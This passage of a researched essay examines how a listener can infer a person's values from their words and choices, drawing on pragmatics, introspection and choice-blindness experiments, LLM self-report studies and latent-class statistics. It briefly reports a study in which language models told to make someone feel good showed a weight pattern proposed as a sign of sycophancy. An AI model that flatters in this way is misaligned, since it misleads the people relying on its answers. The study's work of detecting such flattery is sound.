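A tourist who always picked the best mushroom would average 1.75, so a single remark conveyed much of what there was to know. The listener model that inferred the number of patches did slightly better than the one that was given it. Sumers and colleagues take this as a sign that people didn't follow the speaker model exactly, even when the experiment controlled their goals.

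A speaker who cares only about the tourist's reward should exaggerate, for instance by claiming that spotted mushrooms are worth +2, to make the tourist more likely to pick them. Participants often departed from the model by giving the true value, although it earned the tourist less. They apparently cared about accuracy for its own sake, which seems encouraging because a listener who knew this could infer more from their descriptions.

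The researchers had taught participants the point values that the paper calls their reward functions and describes the pragmatic listener as recovering. Participants had no reason to hide these values, and they picked their words from menus, so the listener model had the full list of options. Sumers and colleagues also assumed that β is positive, set it to the value that worked best on these utterances, and treated the meanings of the words as known. The experiment gives good evidence that people choose words sensibly when they want to help and know what is valuable, but it doesn't test whether they would do the same when telling a host what they want.

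### Listeners who expect too much of a speaker

A listener can infer more from an utterance by using a detailed model of the speaker, but can also be misled if the speaker doesn't follow that model. Milli and Dragan (2019) study this risk in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, using people's movements instead of their words. They compare a "literal" person, who simply pursues a goal, with a "pedagogic" person, who acts to teach an observer what the goal is.

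Suppose a robot doesn't know whether walking on the grass is allowed, and sees a person take the pavement. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take either route, so a robot that began with even odds should think it two-thirds likely that grass is forbidden. A pedagogic person would walk on the grass if it were allowed, to show the robot that it was. So a robot that expects teaching will be certain that grass is forbidden, which is far too strong a conclusion if the person was just walking home.

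Milli and Dragan prove that one kind of mistake is never worse than the other in any game where the person and robot share a payoff. Writing each pair as (person, robot), the ranking is

(pedagogic, pedagogic) ≥ (pedagogic, literal) ≥ (literal, literal) ≥ (literal, pedagogic).

The proof has three steps. First, a pedagogic robot is the best response to a pedagogic person, so replacing it with a literal robot can't improve the result. Second, a pedagogic person adapts to the literal robot, so they do at least as well together as a literal person would with the same robot. Third, a literal robot is the best response to a literal person, so a pedagogic robot can't do better with that person. It follows from the last two steps that a robot that takes a teacher literally does at least as well as one that expects teaching from a literal person.

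They checked this against data from 60 people who moved through a grid in which tiles of three colors could each be safe or costly. Some participants knew that a learner would see their route. A program built to interpret routes as teaching did worse than the literal model with the other participants, as the proof predicts. It also did slightly worse with the people who were trying to teach, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. About 30 percent of those people behaved more like the literal model, which only partly explains the result.

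The same thing can happen in conversation. If the diner says "Fruit would be fine", a host who expects guests to choose the most revealing words will hear reluctance, because a guest who was keen on fruit would have said "Fruit, please!" The host may be wrong, since some people just talk that way. But taking words literally isn't always safer. In the mushroom experiment, even the listeners that assumed a fixed number of patches did better than the literal listener. The guides had been asked to choose the most helpful utterance, so the listeners were right to expect help.

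Milli and Dragan show that making a speaker model predict speech more accurately can make inferences about values worse. In an example adapted from theirs, three of nine diners want cake and six want fruit. Of those who want cake, two say "cake" and one says "either". Of those who want fruit, four say "fruit" and two say "either". One host correctly believes that a third of the people who want fruit say "either", while another wrongly believes that two-thirds do. Both are right about what people who want cake say, and both start by assuming that a diner is equally likely to want cake or fruit.

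When a diner says "either", the host with the accurate model still thinks cake and fruit are equally likely. The host with the inaccurate model thinks fruit is twice as likely, which is correct for this group. The inaccurate model does better because its error compensates for the mistaken starting odds, which should have been two to one for fruit. So a host who tests a speaker model only by how well it predicts people's words won't notice a mistaken belief about what people usually want.

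### Kind answers

The speaker models described so far don't allow for tact. In *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020) add it by letting a speaker weigh three aims: informing the listener, making the listener feel good, and coming across as someone who cares about both.

In their experiment, 202 people read about a character such as Ann, whose friend Bob has just recited a poem and asks how it was. The researchers gave Ann's opinion as a rating from zero to three hearts and said whether she wanted to be informative, kind or both. Participants chose what she would say by combining "It was" or "It wasn't" with "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing". When Ann thought the poem was bad and wanted to be both informative and kind, participants tended to choose negations such as "It wasn't terrible". The full model accounted for 97 percent of the variation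 in responses, compared with 83 percent for a model in which speakers only want to inform. The estimated weight on making Bob feel good was 0.02 when Ann wanted to be informative and 0.31 when she wanted to be kind.

Yoon and colleagues could estimate these weights because they had decided how many hearts the poem deserved. A simplified version shows what happens without that knowledge. *The alignment model of indirect communication* gives a form of the model with two aims:

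U = w × (how informative the utterance is) + (1 − w) × (how much it pleases the listener).

Suppose the cook asks the diner about the cake, and the diner can say "good" or "bad". A true answer scores 1 for informing and a false one scores 0. "Good" scores 1 for pleasing and "bad" scores 0. If an experimenter has told us that the diner disliked the cake and that β is 2, we can work out w from how often the diner says "good". For example, if they say it half the time, w must be ½. But if we have to infer the diner's opinion as well, very different diners can give the same answers:

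| Diner's opinion of the cake | w | β | Chance of "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liked it | Any value from 0 to 1 | 2 | 88% |
| Disliked it | 0 | 2 | 88% |
| Disliked it | ¼ | 4 | 88% |

The cook can learn more by changing the audience. In this model, a diner who liked the cake has no conflict between honesty and kindness, so w doesn't affect their answer. If the diner praises the cake to the cook but criticizes it to a stranger, and β stays the same, they must have disliked it. This conclusion depends on the rule that the two weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. Without this rule, a diner who liked the cake but enjoys belittling cooks in their absence would give the same two answers. Yoon and colleagues' model has a similar rule, which excludes speakers who want to hurt or mislead.

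Wanting to be kind is also one of the diner's values, so a host has to infer from one sentence both how kind the diner is and what they think of the cake. Participants predicted what a fictional character would say, so the results may partly reflect shared beliefs about politeness rather than what people say when a friend asks.

In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fitted the three-aim model to answers from Claude, Gemini and GPT models, using the same kinds of scenario with ratings from one to five stars. Versions that reasoned before answering leaned more toward appearing informative. Instructions to be informative or kind changed the estimated weights in the expected direction, and by more than they did for people. When the models were told to make someone feel good, the fitted weights matched a pattern the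 researchers had proposed as a sign of sycophancy, with a high weight on appearing kind but little on actually informing or pleasing the listener.

They also trained two smaller models on different sets of human and synthetic feedback. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training, and the choice of starting model seemed to matter more than the choice of feedback.

These weights usefully summarize how a model's answers vary, and may help developers notice flattery. It is less clear that they measure anything we should call the model's values. The prompt states the speaker's true opinion, as it did for the human participants, so the method again relies on knowing what the speaker thinks. Because a sentence of instructions can change the weights so much, someone would also have to decide which instructions bring out the model's real priorities. Murthy and colleagues caution that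 the aims that explain human politeness may not best describe language models.

### Speakers who are wrong about the facts

People can choose their words carefully and still mislead a listener because they misunderstand what they are judging. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) examines this problem for people who evaluate AI systems whose behavior they can't fully follow. Lang and Forré propose modeling what the evaluator believes about the behavior and using that model to interpret the feedback.

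Suppose the diner gives a point for fruit and takes one away for added sugar. They rate a fruit salad at 1 and a cake at −1, without knowing that the cook has sweetened the salad. A host who assumes that the diner knows the ingredients will infer that fruit is worth 2, since the salad scored 1 despite its sugar. A host who knows what the diner believes will correctly infer that fruit is worth 1, and that the diner would rate this salad at 0 if they knew about the sugar.

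We can write the diner's values as a list of weights θ, one for each feature of a dish. Let b(x) be the features the diner believes dish x has, and f(x) the features it really has. The diner's feedback reflects θ·b(x), the score of the dish as they imagine it, while the host wants to know θ·f(x). Even with unlimited feedback, the host can't distinguish θ from θ + d if d·b(x) = 0 for every dish the diner might judge, because both lists of weights give the same scores.

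This ambiguity is harmless if every such d also satisfies d·f(x) = 0 for every dish the host might serve. That is, any change to the diner's values that leaves all their ratings the same must also leave the real worth of every dish the same. For example, if a diner believes that no dessert contains nuts, the host can't learn from their ratings how they feel about nuts. The host doesn't need to know if the diner is right, but if some desserts do contain nuts, the host could serve one to a diner who would be horrified to find out, and collecting more ratings of the same kind would not prevent it.

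People are bound to have some false beliefs, and researchers can use the condition to identify which ones matter. It applies once the host knows what the diner believes and how their scores turn into words, so the host still needs a positive β. It also assumes that the diner uses the right weights in their ratings, so they may be wrong about what is in the salad but not about how much they care about sugar.

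## Whether people know the values they report

The speaker models above assume that people can consult their own values. Whether the diner can do this depends on what produces the sentence "I prefer fruit."

### Three possible origins of an answer

The diner might answer by noticing whatever makes them choose one food over another and describing it, as they would describe a toothache. An honest answer would then give the host a second source of evidence about something the host could otherwise only infer from what the diner eats.

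The diner might instead infer the answer from their own conduct. The psychologist Daryl Bem, who developed this idea as self-perception theory, gave the example of someone who is asked whether they like brown bread and replies that they must, since they are always eating it. A diner who reasons like this faces the same problem as the host. Suppose they think there is a probability q that they take what they want, and that otherwise they always take cake. After taking the cake, they should think

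odds of wanting cake over fruit = starting odds × 1 / (1 − q).

One diner starts with even odds between wanting cake and wanting fruit, and sets q at ¾. This gives odds of 4 to 1 for cake, so they say "I prefer cake". A second diner believes that people raised as they were are three times as likely to want fruit as cake, and sets q at ¼. Their odds for cake are 4 to 9, so they say "I prefer fruit". Both diners took the same cake and may want the same thing. A host who saw them take the cake learns from their answers only what each diner assumes about themselves.

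Most people remember thousands of meals that a dinner host never saw, and they can tell the host what those meals suggest about their tastes. But Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies even to an observer who knows what a person would do in every situation, so a diner with a perfect memory could not work out from it alone which of their choices were mistakes.

A third possibility is that the statement helps form the value. A diner who has never thought about the matter may make up their mind by saying "I prefer fruit", and then choose fruit because they said so. The host can't check this answer against an earlier preference, because there wasn't a definite one. Watching what the diner does next would be more useful, as would wording the question carefully, since the question helped produce the value.

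The same person might notice that they hate coriander, infer that they like brown bread, and decide on the spot how much they care about a distant forest.

### People who give the wrong reasons

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. They reviewed evidence that people sometimes don't notice something that influenced their response, or don't realize it had any influence. In one of their own studies, 52 shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was best. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the researchers asked whether position could have affected the choice, nearly everyone denied it.

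Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices with general theories about why people choose things. To support this, they asked outsiders to guess what had influenced the participants in various experiments. The outsiders' guesses resembled the participants' own explanations and were about as accurate, which suggests that the participants weren't using any private information.

Psychologists have disagreed about how far to generalize from this. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* contrasts Nisbett and Wilson's pessimism with the view of K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who argued in 1984 that verbal reports should again become an important source of data. Much of their case concerned people thinking aloud during a task, which may be easier than explaining a choice afterwards. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that skeptics about introspection misread the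 stocking study because they are wrong about what introspection is supposed to reveal.

The study is also weaker evidence about values than it seems. The shoppers presumably knew that they wanted good stockings. They were wrong about what decided their choice between identical pairs. That error concerns how they chose (their planner) rather than what they valued (their reward function). Nisbett and Wilson granted that people know more than observers do about their own emotions, evaluations and plans.

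This only partly reassures the host, who wants help telling the diner's values from the diner's errors. "I took the cake because I was weak" explains a choice, and Nisbett and Wilson found explanations of choices unreliable. The diner could know that they like both foods and still be wrong about why they took the cake.

### Defending a choice nobody made

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues reported a more dramatic failure, which they called choice blindness. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. The experimenter sometimes handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked for their reasons, but on three trials used sleight of hand to give them the rejected one instead. Participants noticed 13 percent of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26 percent even when the researchers counted everyone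 who later claimed to have suspected something.

The other participants explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down, and some cited details that only that face had, such as earrings. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) compared the wording of these explanations with that of explanations for real choices and found very few differences.

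When people explain a choice they never made, they can't be reporting what caused it. Since explanations of real choices look much the same, people may have made up some of those too. The resemblance doesn't prove this, because an accurate explanation can look like an invented one.

In *Magic at the Marketplace* (2010), Hall, Johansson and colleagues asked supermarket customers to taste two jams or smell two teas, choose one, and then try it again while explaining their choice. Before the second try, the researchers secretly switched the samples. Customers noticed no more than a third of the switches, and no more than half even with jams as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

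But they had only just seen these products and had little reason to care which they got. *People confabulate with high confidence* links made-up explanations to decisions with weak internal support, and notes that in other experiments people had reasonable insight into what drove their decisions. The host should probably trust a diner's explanation least when the diner has no strong preference, which is also when serving the wrong dessert matters least.

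A 2014 study by Johansson and colleagues found that people who had accepted a swapped face as the one they chose were more likely to choose that face in a later round. Defending the choice may have helped create the preference, or participants may have inferred from their apparent choice that they liked the face. Either way, a host who asks "Why do you prefer fruit?" may change the preference they want to learn about.

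### Naming the weights behind a choice

Explaining a single choice is a hard test of self-knowledge, because something trivial may have decided the choice. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, instead tested how well people know the general pattern of their choices. Participants chose 100 times between two homes to rent or two films. Each option had nine listed attributes, such as a home's size or the traffic nearby. Participants learned only afterwards that they had to report how much they had cared about each attribute.

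The researchers estimated the weights that best explained each person's choices and compared them with the weights the person reported. They allowed for several shortcuts, such as choosing based on one attribute and ignoring the rest. Only 40 percent of people weighed all the attributes in the textbook way. Many earlier studies had assumed that everyone did, which may have made people seem less self-aware than they were.

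About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, so they could get a perfect score just by naming it. The third column below leaves out everyone who used only one attribute. The last column gives the accuracy of outside observers, who saw all of one person's choices and were paid more for better guesses of the weights.

| Choice | Average correlation between reported and estimated weights | Without people who used one attribute | Outside observers |
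|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, same pairs for everyone | 0.80 | 0.75 | About 0.63 |
| Homes, different pairs for each person | 0.86 | 0.82 | Not tested |
| Films | 0.57 | 0.52 | About 0.32 |

These results surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for homes, and their average prediction was 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80 or higher.

The most informative part of the study is its comparison of people's own reports with observers' guesses. Nisbett and Wilson had used such a comparison to argue that people have no special access to their own minds, but here people's reports explained more of the variation in the estimated weights than observers' guesses did. They explained twice as much for homes and five times as much for films, so people weren't just inferring their weights from the 100 choices.

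Participants might still have been inferring their values from a lifetime of other choices, or from beliefs about themselves, such as "I could never live in a small flat." Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they were demographically similar to the person they judged. But they acknowledge that they can't rule it out.

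People knew less about how they had combined the attributes. Between 35 and 47 percent correctly identified the shortcuts they had used, compared with about 17 percent expected from guessing. Accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and people's ratings of their own insight didn't reliably predict how accurate they were.

### What a match between words and choices leaves open

Morris and colleagues could not observe anyone's weights directly, so they estimated them from choices, using models that assume a person applies the same weights throughout and that the attributes don't interact. They argue that any flaws in these models add noise, so people's true accuracy is probably higher than it appears. That argument is reasonable, but it is about how people choose, and the host wants to know what they value.

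Suppose the weight that moves a choice, c, is the sum of how much the diner values an attribute, v, and an error, b:

c = v + b.

Choices provide evidence about c. Any set of values fits them equally well if we set b = c − v. For example, suppose a diner's choices of dessert give sweetness a weight of 0.8 and healthiness a weight of 0.2:

| | Sweetness | Healthiness |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that move the diner's choices | 0.8 | 0.2 |
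| Values, if the diner makes no errors | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Values, if temptation adds 0.6 to sweetness and takes 0.6 from healthiness | 0.2 | 0.8 |

A diner who knows exactly what drove their choices will report 0.8 and 0.2 in both cases, matching the choices perfectly. If a weak-willed diner knows their values exactly and reports those instead, they will answer 0.2 and 0.8, which the study would count as a failure of introspection.

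A match therefore shows that a person's choices and words agree when a researcher describes both with the same model. It shows that the person has access to their values only if the choices expressed those values. That is an assumption about the planner, and the host hoped to replace it by asking. The assumption is fairly safe for hypothetical homes, since few people are tempted by a large kitchen against their better judgment. It is much less safe for someone deciding whether to eat cake, because cake can tempt people in that way.

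### Cushman on why people rationalize

The psychologist Fiery Cushman accepts that people often invent reasons for what they have done, but argues in "Rationalization is rational" (2020) that doing so is useful. Much of what people do comes from habit, instinct or social norms, without reasoning about how to get what they want. These influences can still contain useful information, because people form habits around what has worked for them, and evolution has shaped their instincts. People extract this information by asking which beliefs and desires would have made the action rational, and then adopting them.

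For example, a diner who habitually takes fruit after a heavy meal might conclude that they like to finish with something light. This is a false explanation of why they took the fruit, because they never reasoned this way before. But they can now use it to infer that they would also enjoy a sorbet. Cushman compares the process to inverse reinforcement learning, with the person observing their own behavior.

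If the diner arrives at "I prefer fruit" this way, the report depends on the assumption that their past behavior was rational. A diner who takes cake every evening out of habit will therefore conclude that they love cake, as a program that assumes noisy rationality would, and this conclusion may then make them want cake. Their words, desires and choices will all agree, but the host can't tell from this agreement what they wanted before.

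In a commentary published alongside Cushman's article, the philosopher Jake Quilty-Dunn argued that much rationalization instead protects people's self-image. When people change their attitudes to make sense of something they have done, they are often defending that image against evidence that they are incompetent or immoral. This may keep them motivated, but it doesn't extract useful information from their behavior. In another commentary, P. Kyle Stanford and colleagues suggested that rationalizing benefits people mainly by making them more predictable to others, even when it makes their beliefs less accurate.

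The difference matters to the host because the two accounts predict different reports from a diner who has just eaten cake. If Cushman is right, the diner should tend to say "I must like cake". If Quilty-Dunn is right and the diner thinks of themselves as a healthy eater, they may say "I really prefer fruit, that was just a small slice". The first diner infers too much from their choices and the second too little. Both kinds of rationalization probably happen, and we can't tell which one has occurred just from the fact that someone invented a reason. But Morris and colleagues' results suggest that people know something about their choices that they didn't infer from the choices alone.

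### Asking a system whose weights are known

Researchers can't give a person a set of preferences and then check whether the person reports them correctly, but they can come closer to this with language models. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to make choices on behalf of 100 characters, such as choosing condos for Macbeth. Each character had randomly generated weights for five attributes. The training data included 50 of each character's choices but never the weights. The researchers then asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute.

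| Correlation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights estimated from the model's choices, and the intended weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Weights the model reported, and weights estimated from its choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training on examples of accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

This is a cleaner test than the human studies. The weights were random, so a model couldn't guess them from common sense, and models that hadn't received the training reported weights that had almost no correlation with them. The researchers asked for choices and reports in separate conversations, so a model couldn't infer its weights from its earlier choices. Most importantly, the researchers wrote both the reward function behind the training examples and the planner, which picked the option with the higher score. They could therefore check whether the weights they estimated from choices were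 close to the ones they had intended.

Training on accurate reports also improved the models' reports of preferences that the researchers hadn't installed. When the models chose for 100 new characters, the correlation between their reports and their choices rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

Knowing the weights doesn't remove every ambiguity. The intended weights were Macbeth's, and it isn't obvious that a model playing Macbeth values what he values. A network can also imitate a planner–reward pair without containing it, since the reversed pair would have produced the same examples. Without installed weights, researchers must return to a choice model. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, for instance, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) inferred the values of an agent in a simple maze game by assuming that its moves were noisily rational.

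### Accurate reports without introspection

An accurate report also doesn't show that the model introspected. In *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, Morris and Plunkett point out that training might make a model choose large condos and separately make it say it likes them, without the statement depending on whatever produces the choices. Similarly, someone may correctly say that they judge risks by how easily examples come to mind, because they have read that everyone does.

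Researchers disagree about which explanation fits. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) says that models must use privileged access to their own workings when they describe tendencies acquired in training. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel are more doubtful in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026). They say that Plunkett and colleagues had strong controls against guessing, but that the reports may come from stored self-knowledge.

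Singh and colleagues also reexamined two other kinds of experiment. In one, models had seemed to predict labels that researchers computed from the models' internal states, but simple classifiers that saw only the input predicted them equally well. In the other, models had seemed to detect when researchers altered their internal states. Four models often reported tampering when the researchers had only given them an unusual prompt, so they may have been detecting that something was odd without identifying what it was.

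Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked inside a model for evidence that its reports and choices have a common cause. They repeated the character experiment with an open model, Qwen3-32B, and tested it at two points in training:

| Correlation | After 1,000 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Weights estimated from choices, and intended weights | 0.82 | 0.92 |
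| Reported weights, and weights estimated from choices | 0.25 | 0.83 |

The model first learned to choose by the weights and only much later could report them, although nobody trained it to do so. Two smaller models also learned to choose well, but their reports were negatively correlated with their choices.

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Accurate reporting seemed to require storing the preferences in fairly early layers, perhaps because the parts of the model that put things into words could then use them. When the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in a 14-billion-parameter model, its reports became markedly more accurate.

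The researchers then made 32 pairs of models that chose equally well, each with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter. They measured how much each part of the added training contributed to choosing and to reporting. The similarity between the two patterns averaged 0.34 in accurate reporters and 0.08 in inaccurate ones. This supports the idea that accurate reporters were drawing on what drove their choices. But the two groups' scores overlapped, so the method can't yet show whether a particular model is introspecting. An accurate model with a low score may be giving the right answer for an unrelated reason.

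These preferences are small and artificial, and the results are less encouraging elsewhere. In *The Quine Test* (2026), one model wrote a description of itself, and another model used it to answer 110 forced-choice questions with two options each. The descriptions improved the match by less than 0.01, compared with 0.097 when the text listed the first model's actual answers. The exception was a model whose preferences came from an explicit written policy. It could describe that policy well enough for another model to reproduce its preferences.

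The model may have failed to introspect. But descriptions based on a record of its choices did no better, so its preferences may just have been hard to summarize. Reading its own description also changed the model's choices, so here too self-description may do more than report a preference.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews other tests and reports mixed results. A model trained to predict its own behavior did so better than a second model trained on the same behavior. But models' judgments about grammar matched their own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that models were also no better at estimating their own sampling temperature, which controls how random their output is, than at estimating that of other models.

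None of this directly shows how well people know their values. Jessica argues in *The “humans are imperfect reporters too” defense* that we have no solid reason to think human and machine reports come from similar processes, even when both are imperfect. The trained models' correlations of about 0.75 are close to those Morris and colleagues found in people, but different processes can produce similar accuracy. The diner acquired their tastes over years of eating, while the model acquired Macbeth's from 50 choices between condos. The experiments do show that a system can choose by consistent weights and speak fluently about itself, yet still report those weights badly. Finding out whether the diner is like this would require studying people.

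### Davidson's presumption in favor of the speaker

In "First Person Authority" (1984), Davidson argued that we should presume speakers are right about their own attitudes. His argument starts with a speaker who sincerely says something when both speaker and listener know that the speaker holds the sentence true. It doesn't rely on an ability to look inward.

Suppose the diner says "This fruit is ripe", and the host knows only that the diner holds this sentence true. To learn what the diner believes, the host has to interpret the sentence and could get it wrong. The diner can't generally be wrong about what they mean, because the way they regularly use "ripe" is part of what gives the word its meaning when they say it. If they know what the sentence means and that they hold it true, they know what they believe. Davidson thought that without a presumption that speakers know what they mean,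 there would be nothing to interpret.

The argument is fairly convincing for beliefs but helps the host less with preferences. A diner who sincerely says "I prefer fruit" knows that they believe they prefer fruit. But that belief could be wrong, unless believing that we prefer something makes it true.

Davidson meant the presumption to cover desires too. He could start instead with a diner who knows which of two sentences they would rather have true. If the diner also knows what the sentences mean, then they know what they want. But someone who doubts that the diner knows their own preferences will also doubt this starting point. Participants in the choice-blindness experiments knew what "I prefer this face" meant and sincerely believed it, but they had chosen the other face a few seconds earlier.

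Davidson allowed for such mistakes, since evidence can overturn the presumption. He also thought that minds could be partly divided. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he suggested that attitudes in one part of a mind can cause attitudes in another without giving reasons for them, much as one person's desire can cause a desire in someone else. A diner's craving for cake could therefore influence them without fitting the rest of what they want, including the preference they express. Davidson's argument doesn't settle which of these desires the host should satisfy.

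Experimental evidence also supports the presumption, more strongly for some claims than for others. In Morris and colleagues' experiments, people knew what had influenced their choices better than observers paid to infer it from the same choices. A host who has watched the diner at a hundred dinners should therefore usually believe them about whether the cake's sweetness or its texture attracts them. But the experiments didn't test whether people know which of these attractions are weaknesses, so they give the host no similar reason to believe the diner who says "I only took it because I was weak".

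## Checking speech against choices

A host who can't fully trust what the diner eats or what the diner says may still learn more from both together than from either alone. We can treat choices and words as two channels of evidence about the diner's values. A channel's reliability is the probability that it points to the food the diner really prefers. How much the host learns depends on how reliable the channels are and on whether they tend to be wrong at the same time.

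### Combining channels of known reliability

Suppose choices are 70 percent reliable, words are 80 percent reliable, and the host starts with even odds between cake and fruit. Suppose also that errors are independent given the preference, so among diners who want the same food, those who take the wrong one are no more likely than the rest to name the wrong one.

The diner takes cake and says "I prefer fruit", so one channel must be wrong. If the diner wants fruit, the choice was wrong and the words were right, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. If the diner wants cake, the choice was right and the words were wrong, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The probability that the diner wants fruit is therefore

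0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14) = 63%.

The same calculation gives very different answers for other reliabilities:

| Reliability of choices | Reliability of words | The diner takes cake and says | Chance that the diner wants fruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80% | "I prefer fruit" | 63% |
| 80% | 70% | "I prefer fruit" | 37% |
| 75% | 75% | "I prefer fruit" | 50% |
| 70% | 80% | "I prefer cake" | 10% |

When the channels disagree, the host should side with the more reliable one. If they are equally reliable, the host learns nothing from them. When both point to cake, the host can be 90 percent sure of cake, which is more than either channel alone would justify.

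That last figure depends heavily on independence. If the diner just names what is on their plate, the words add no evidence beyond the choice, and the figure stays at 70 percent. If half of all diners answer this way and the rest answer independently, the figure is 78 percent. This problem affects disagreement less, because a diner who took cake and said "I prefer fruit" can't have been naming what was on the plate. The figure of 63 percent still holds.

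### Two channels, one group

The host also needs to know where the 70 and 80 percent came from. The host could estimate them from how often the channels agree across many diners, without knowing what any diner wants. Statisticians call this a latent-class model because it sorts people into classes that nobody observes.

Speech and choice each need two error rates, since people who want cake may misreport more often than people who want fruit. Adding the share of diners who want fruit makes five unknowns. The host can count four combinations of choice and statement, but the fourth count follows from the other three and the total, so only three frequencies are independent.

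Suppose 100 diners produce these results:

| | Says "I prefer cake" | Says "I prefer fruit" |
|---|---|---|
| Takes cake | 36 | 24 |
| Takes fruit | 4 | 36 |

If choices always show what people want, then 60 diners want cake, and 24 of them wrongly say they want fruit. If words always show what people want, then 60 diners want fruit, and 24 of them give in to cake. Both accounts fit the counts exactly, as do many accounts in between, but these two disagree about what the same 24 people want. Adding more diners would not help, because any table comparing what people say with what they choose allows both readings.

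### Two channels, two groups

Doctors face a similar problem when they evaluate a new test against a standard test that also makes mistakes. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, found that testing a second group of people can supply the missing information. They assume that the disease is more common in one group than in the other, that each test has the same error rates in both groups, and that the two tests err independently of each other, both among people who have the disease and among people who don't. The six unknowns are the share of people with the disease in each group and the false positive and false negative rates of each test. The combined results of the two tests give three independent frequencies per group, which makes six in total, enough to estimate the unknowns.

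To see how this works at the buffet, suppose the host counts 100 diners in each of two groups:

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Takes fruit, says "I prefer fruit" | 31 | 46 |
| Takes fruit, says "I prefer cake" | 19 | 16 |
| Takes cake, says "I prefer fruit" | 19 | 22 |
| Takes cake, says "I prefer cake" | 31 | 16 |

In the first group, 50 people take fruit and 50 say they prefer it. In the second, 62 take it and 68 say they prefer it. If the groups differ only in how many people want fruit, that difference changes what people say one and a half times as much as it changes what they choose.

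The host can get the absolute strengths from how often the channels agree. If choices and words were unrelated, about 25 people in the first group would both take fruit and say they prefer it, but 31 do. Let θ be the share who want fruit. Let d be how much more likely a channel is to point to fruit for someone who wants fruit than for someone who wants cake. Independence then implies that

excess agreement = θ(1 − θ) × d(choices) × d(words).

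The excess is 6 percentage points in the first group and 3.84 in the second. Only two sets of values fit all six frequencies:

| | One solution | The other solution |
|---|---|---|
| First group who want fruit | 50% | 50% |
| Second group who want fruit | 80% | 20% |
| Reliability of choices | 70% | 30% |
| Reliability of words | 80% | 20% |

The second solution describes people who usually take the food they don't want and then misreport their preference. This is the sign reversal from earlier sections, and more counting won't remove it. Hui and Walter rule it out by assuming that the standard test is better than chance, which they think reasonable for any test of practical value. The host needs to assume this about only one channel, because in the second solution both channels are worse than chance.

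The method fails if the same share of each group wants fruit, because the second group then adds no new information. It can also mislead if the error rates differ between groups. Suppose the second group belongs to a running club, where 60 percent of the people who want cake are too embarrassed to say so, compared with 20 percent in the first group. A host who assumes equal error rates will conclude that 95 percent of the runners want fruit, when the true figure is 80. The host will also conclude that only 7 percent of people who want cake claim to prefer fruit, so the extra dishonesty in one group makes people look more honest overall.

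This is a serious problem for values, because whatever makes groups want different things may also make them differ in what they will admit. The host has six frequencies and six unknowns, so no data are left to test the assumption. A third group would help by bringing the totals to nine frequencies and seven unknowns, but some violations could still go unnoticed.

Hui and Walter applied their method to two skin tests for tuberculosis, using results from 555 people in a school district and 1,322 at a sanatorium. They estimated that the tests missed 3.4 and 3.1 percent of cases. Doctors in the study that supplied the sanatorium data also gave both tests to 362 patients whose tuberculosis they had confirmed by growing the bacteria, and the tests missed 3.0 and 3.3 percent of them. The close match is encouraging, but a host has no comparable way to confirm what a diner wants.

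### Three channels

A third channel can replace a second group. Suppose the host also records whether each diner looks more pleased when tasting cake or fruit. The three channels have eight possible combinations of results, which give seven independent frequencies. There are also seven unknowns: the share of diners who prefer cake, and two error rates for each channel. If diners' expressions agree more closely with their words than with their choices, and all the errors are independent, then words must follow the hidden preference more closely than choices do.

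Having at least as many frequencies as unknowns doesn't guarantee a unique answer. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2008), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, mention a model with three hidden classes and four yes-or-no variables. It has 14 unknowns and 15 frequencies, yet infinitely many sets of values for the unknowns fit the same data.

They rely instead on a theorem by the mathematician Joseph Kruskal. For each channel, write a table whose rows give the probabilities of its possible results in each hidden class. The channel's Kruskal rank, I, is the largest number such that every set of that many rows is linearly independent, meaning that no row in the set is a weighted sum of the others. With r classes, all of them occupied, the data determine every share and error rate if

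I₁ + I₂ + I₃ ≥ 2r + 2.

For two classes the right-hand side is 6, and a yes-or-no channel has a rank of at most 2, so all three channels must have rank 2. A channel has rank 2 whenever people who want fruit and people who want cake differ in how likely they are to produce a yes. This is easy to satisfy because even a small difference is enough, but a channel unrelated to the preference fails.

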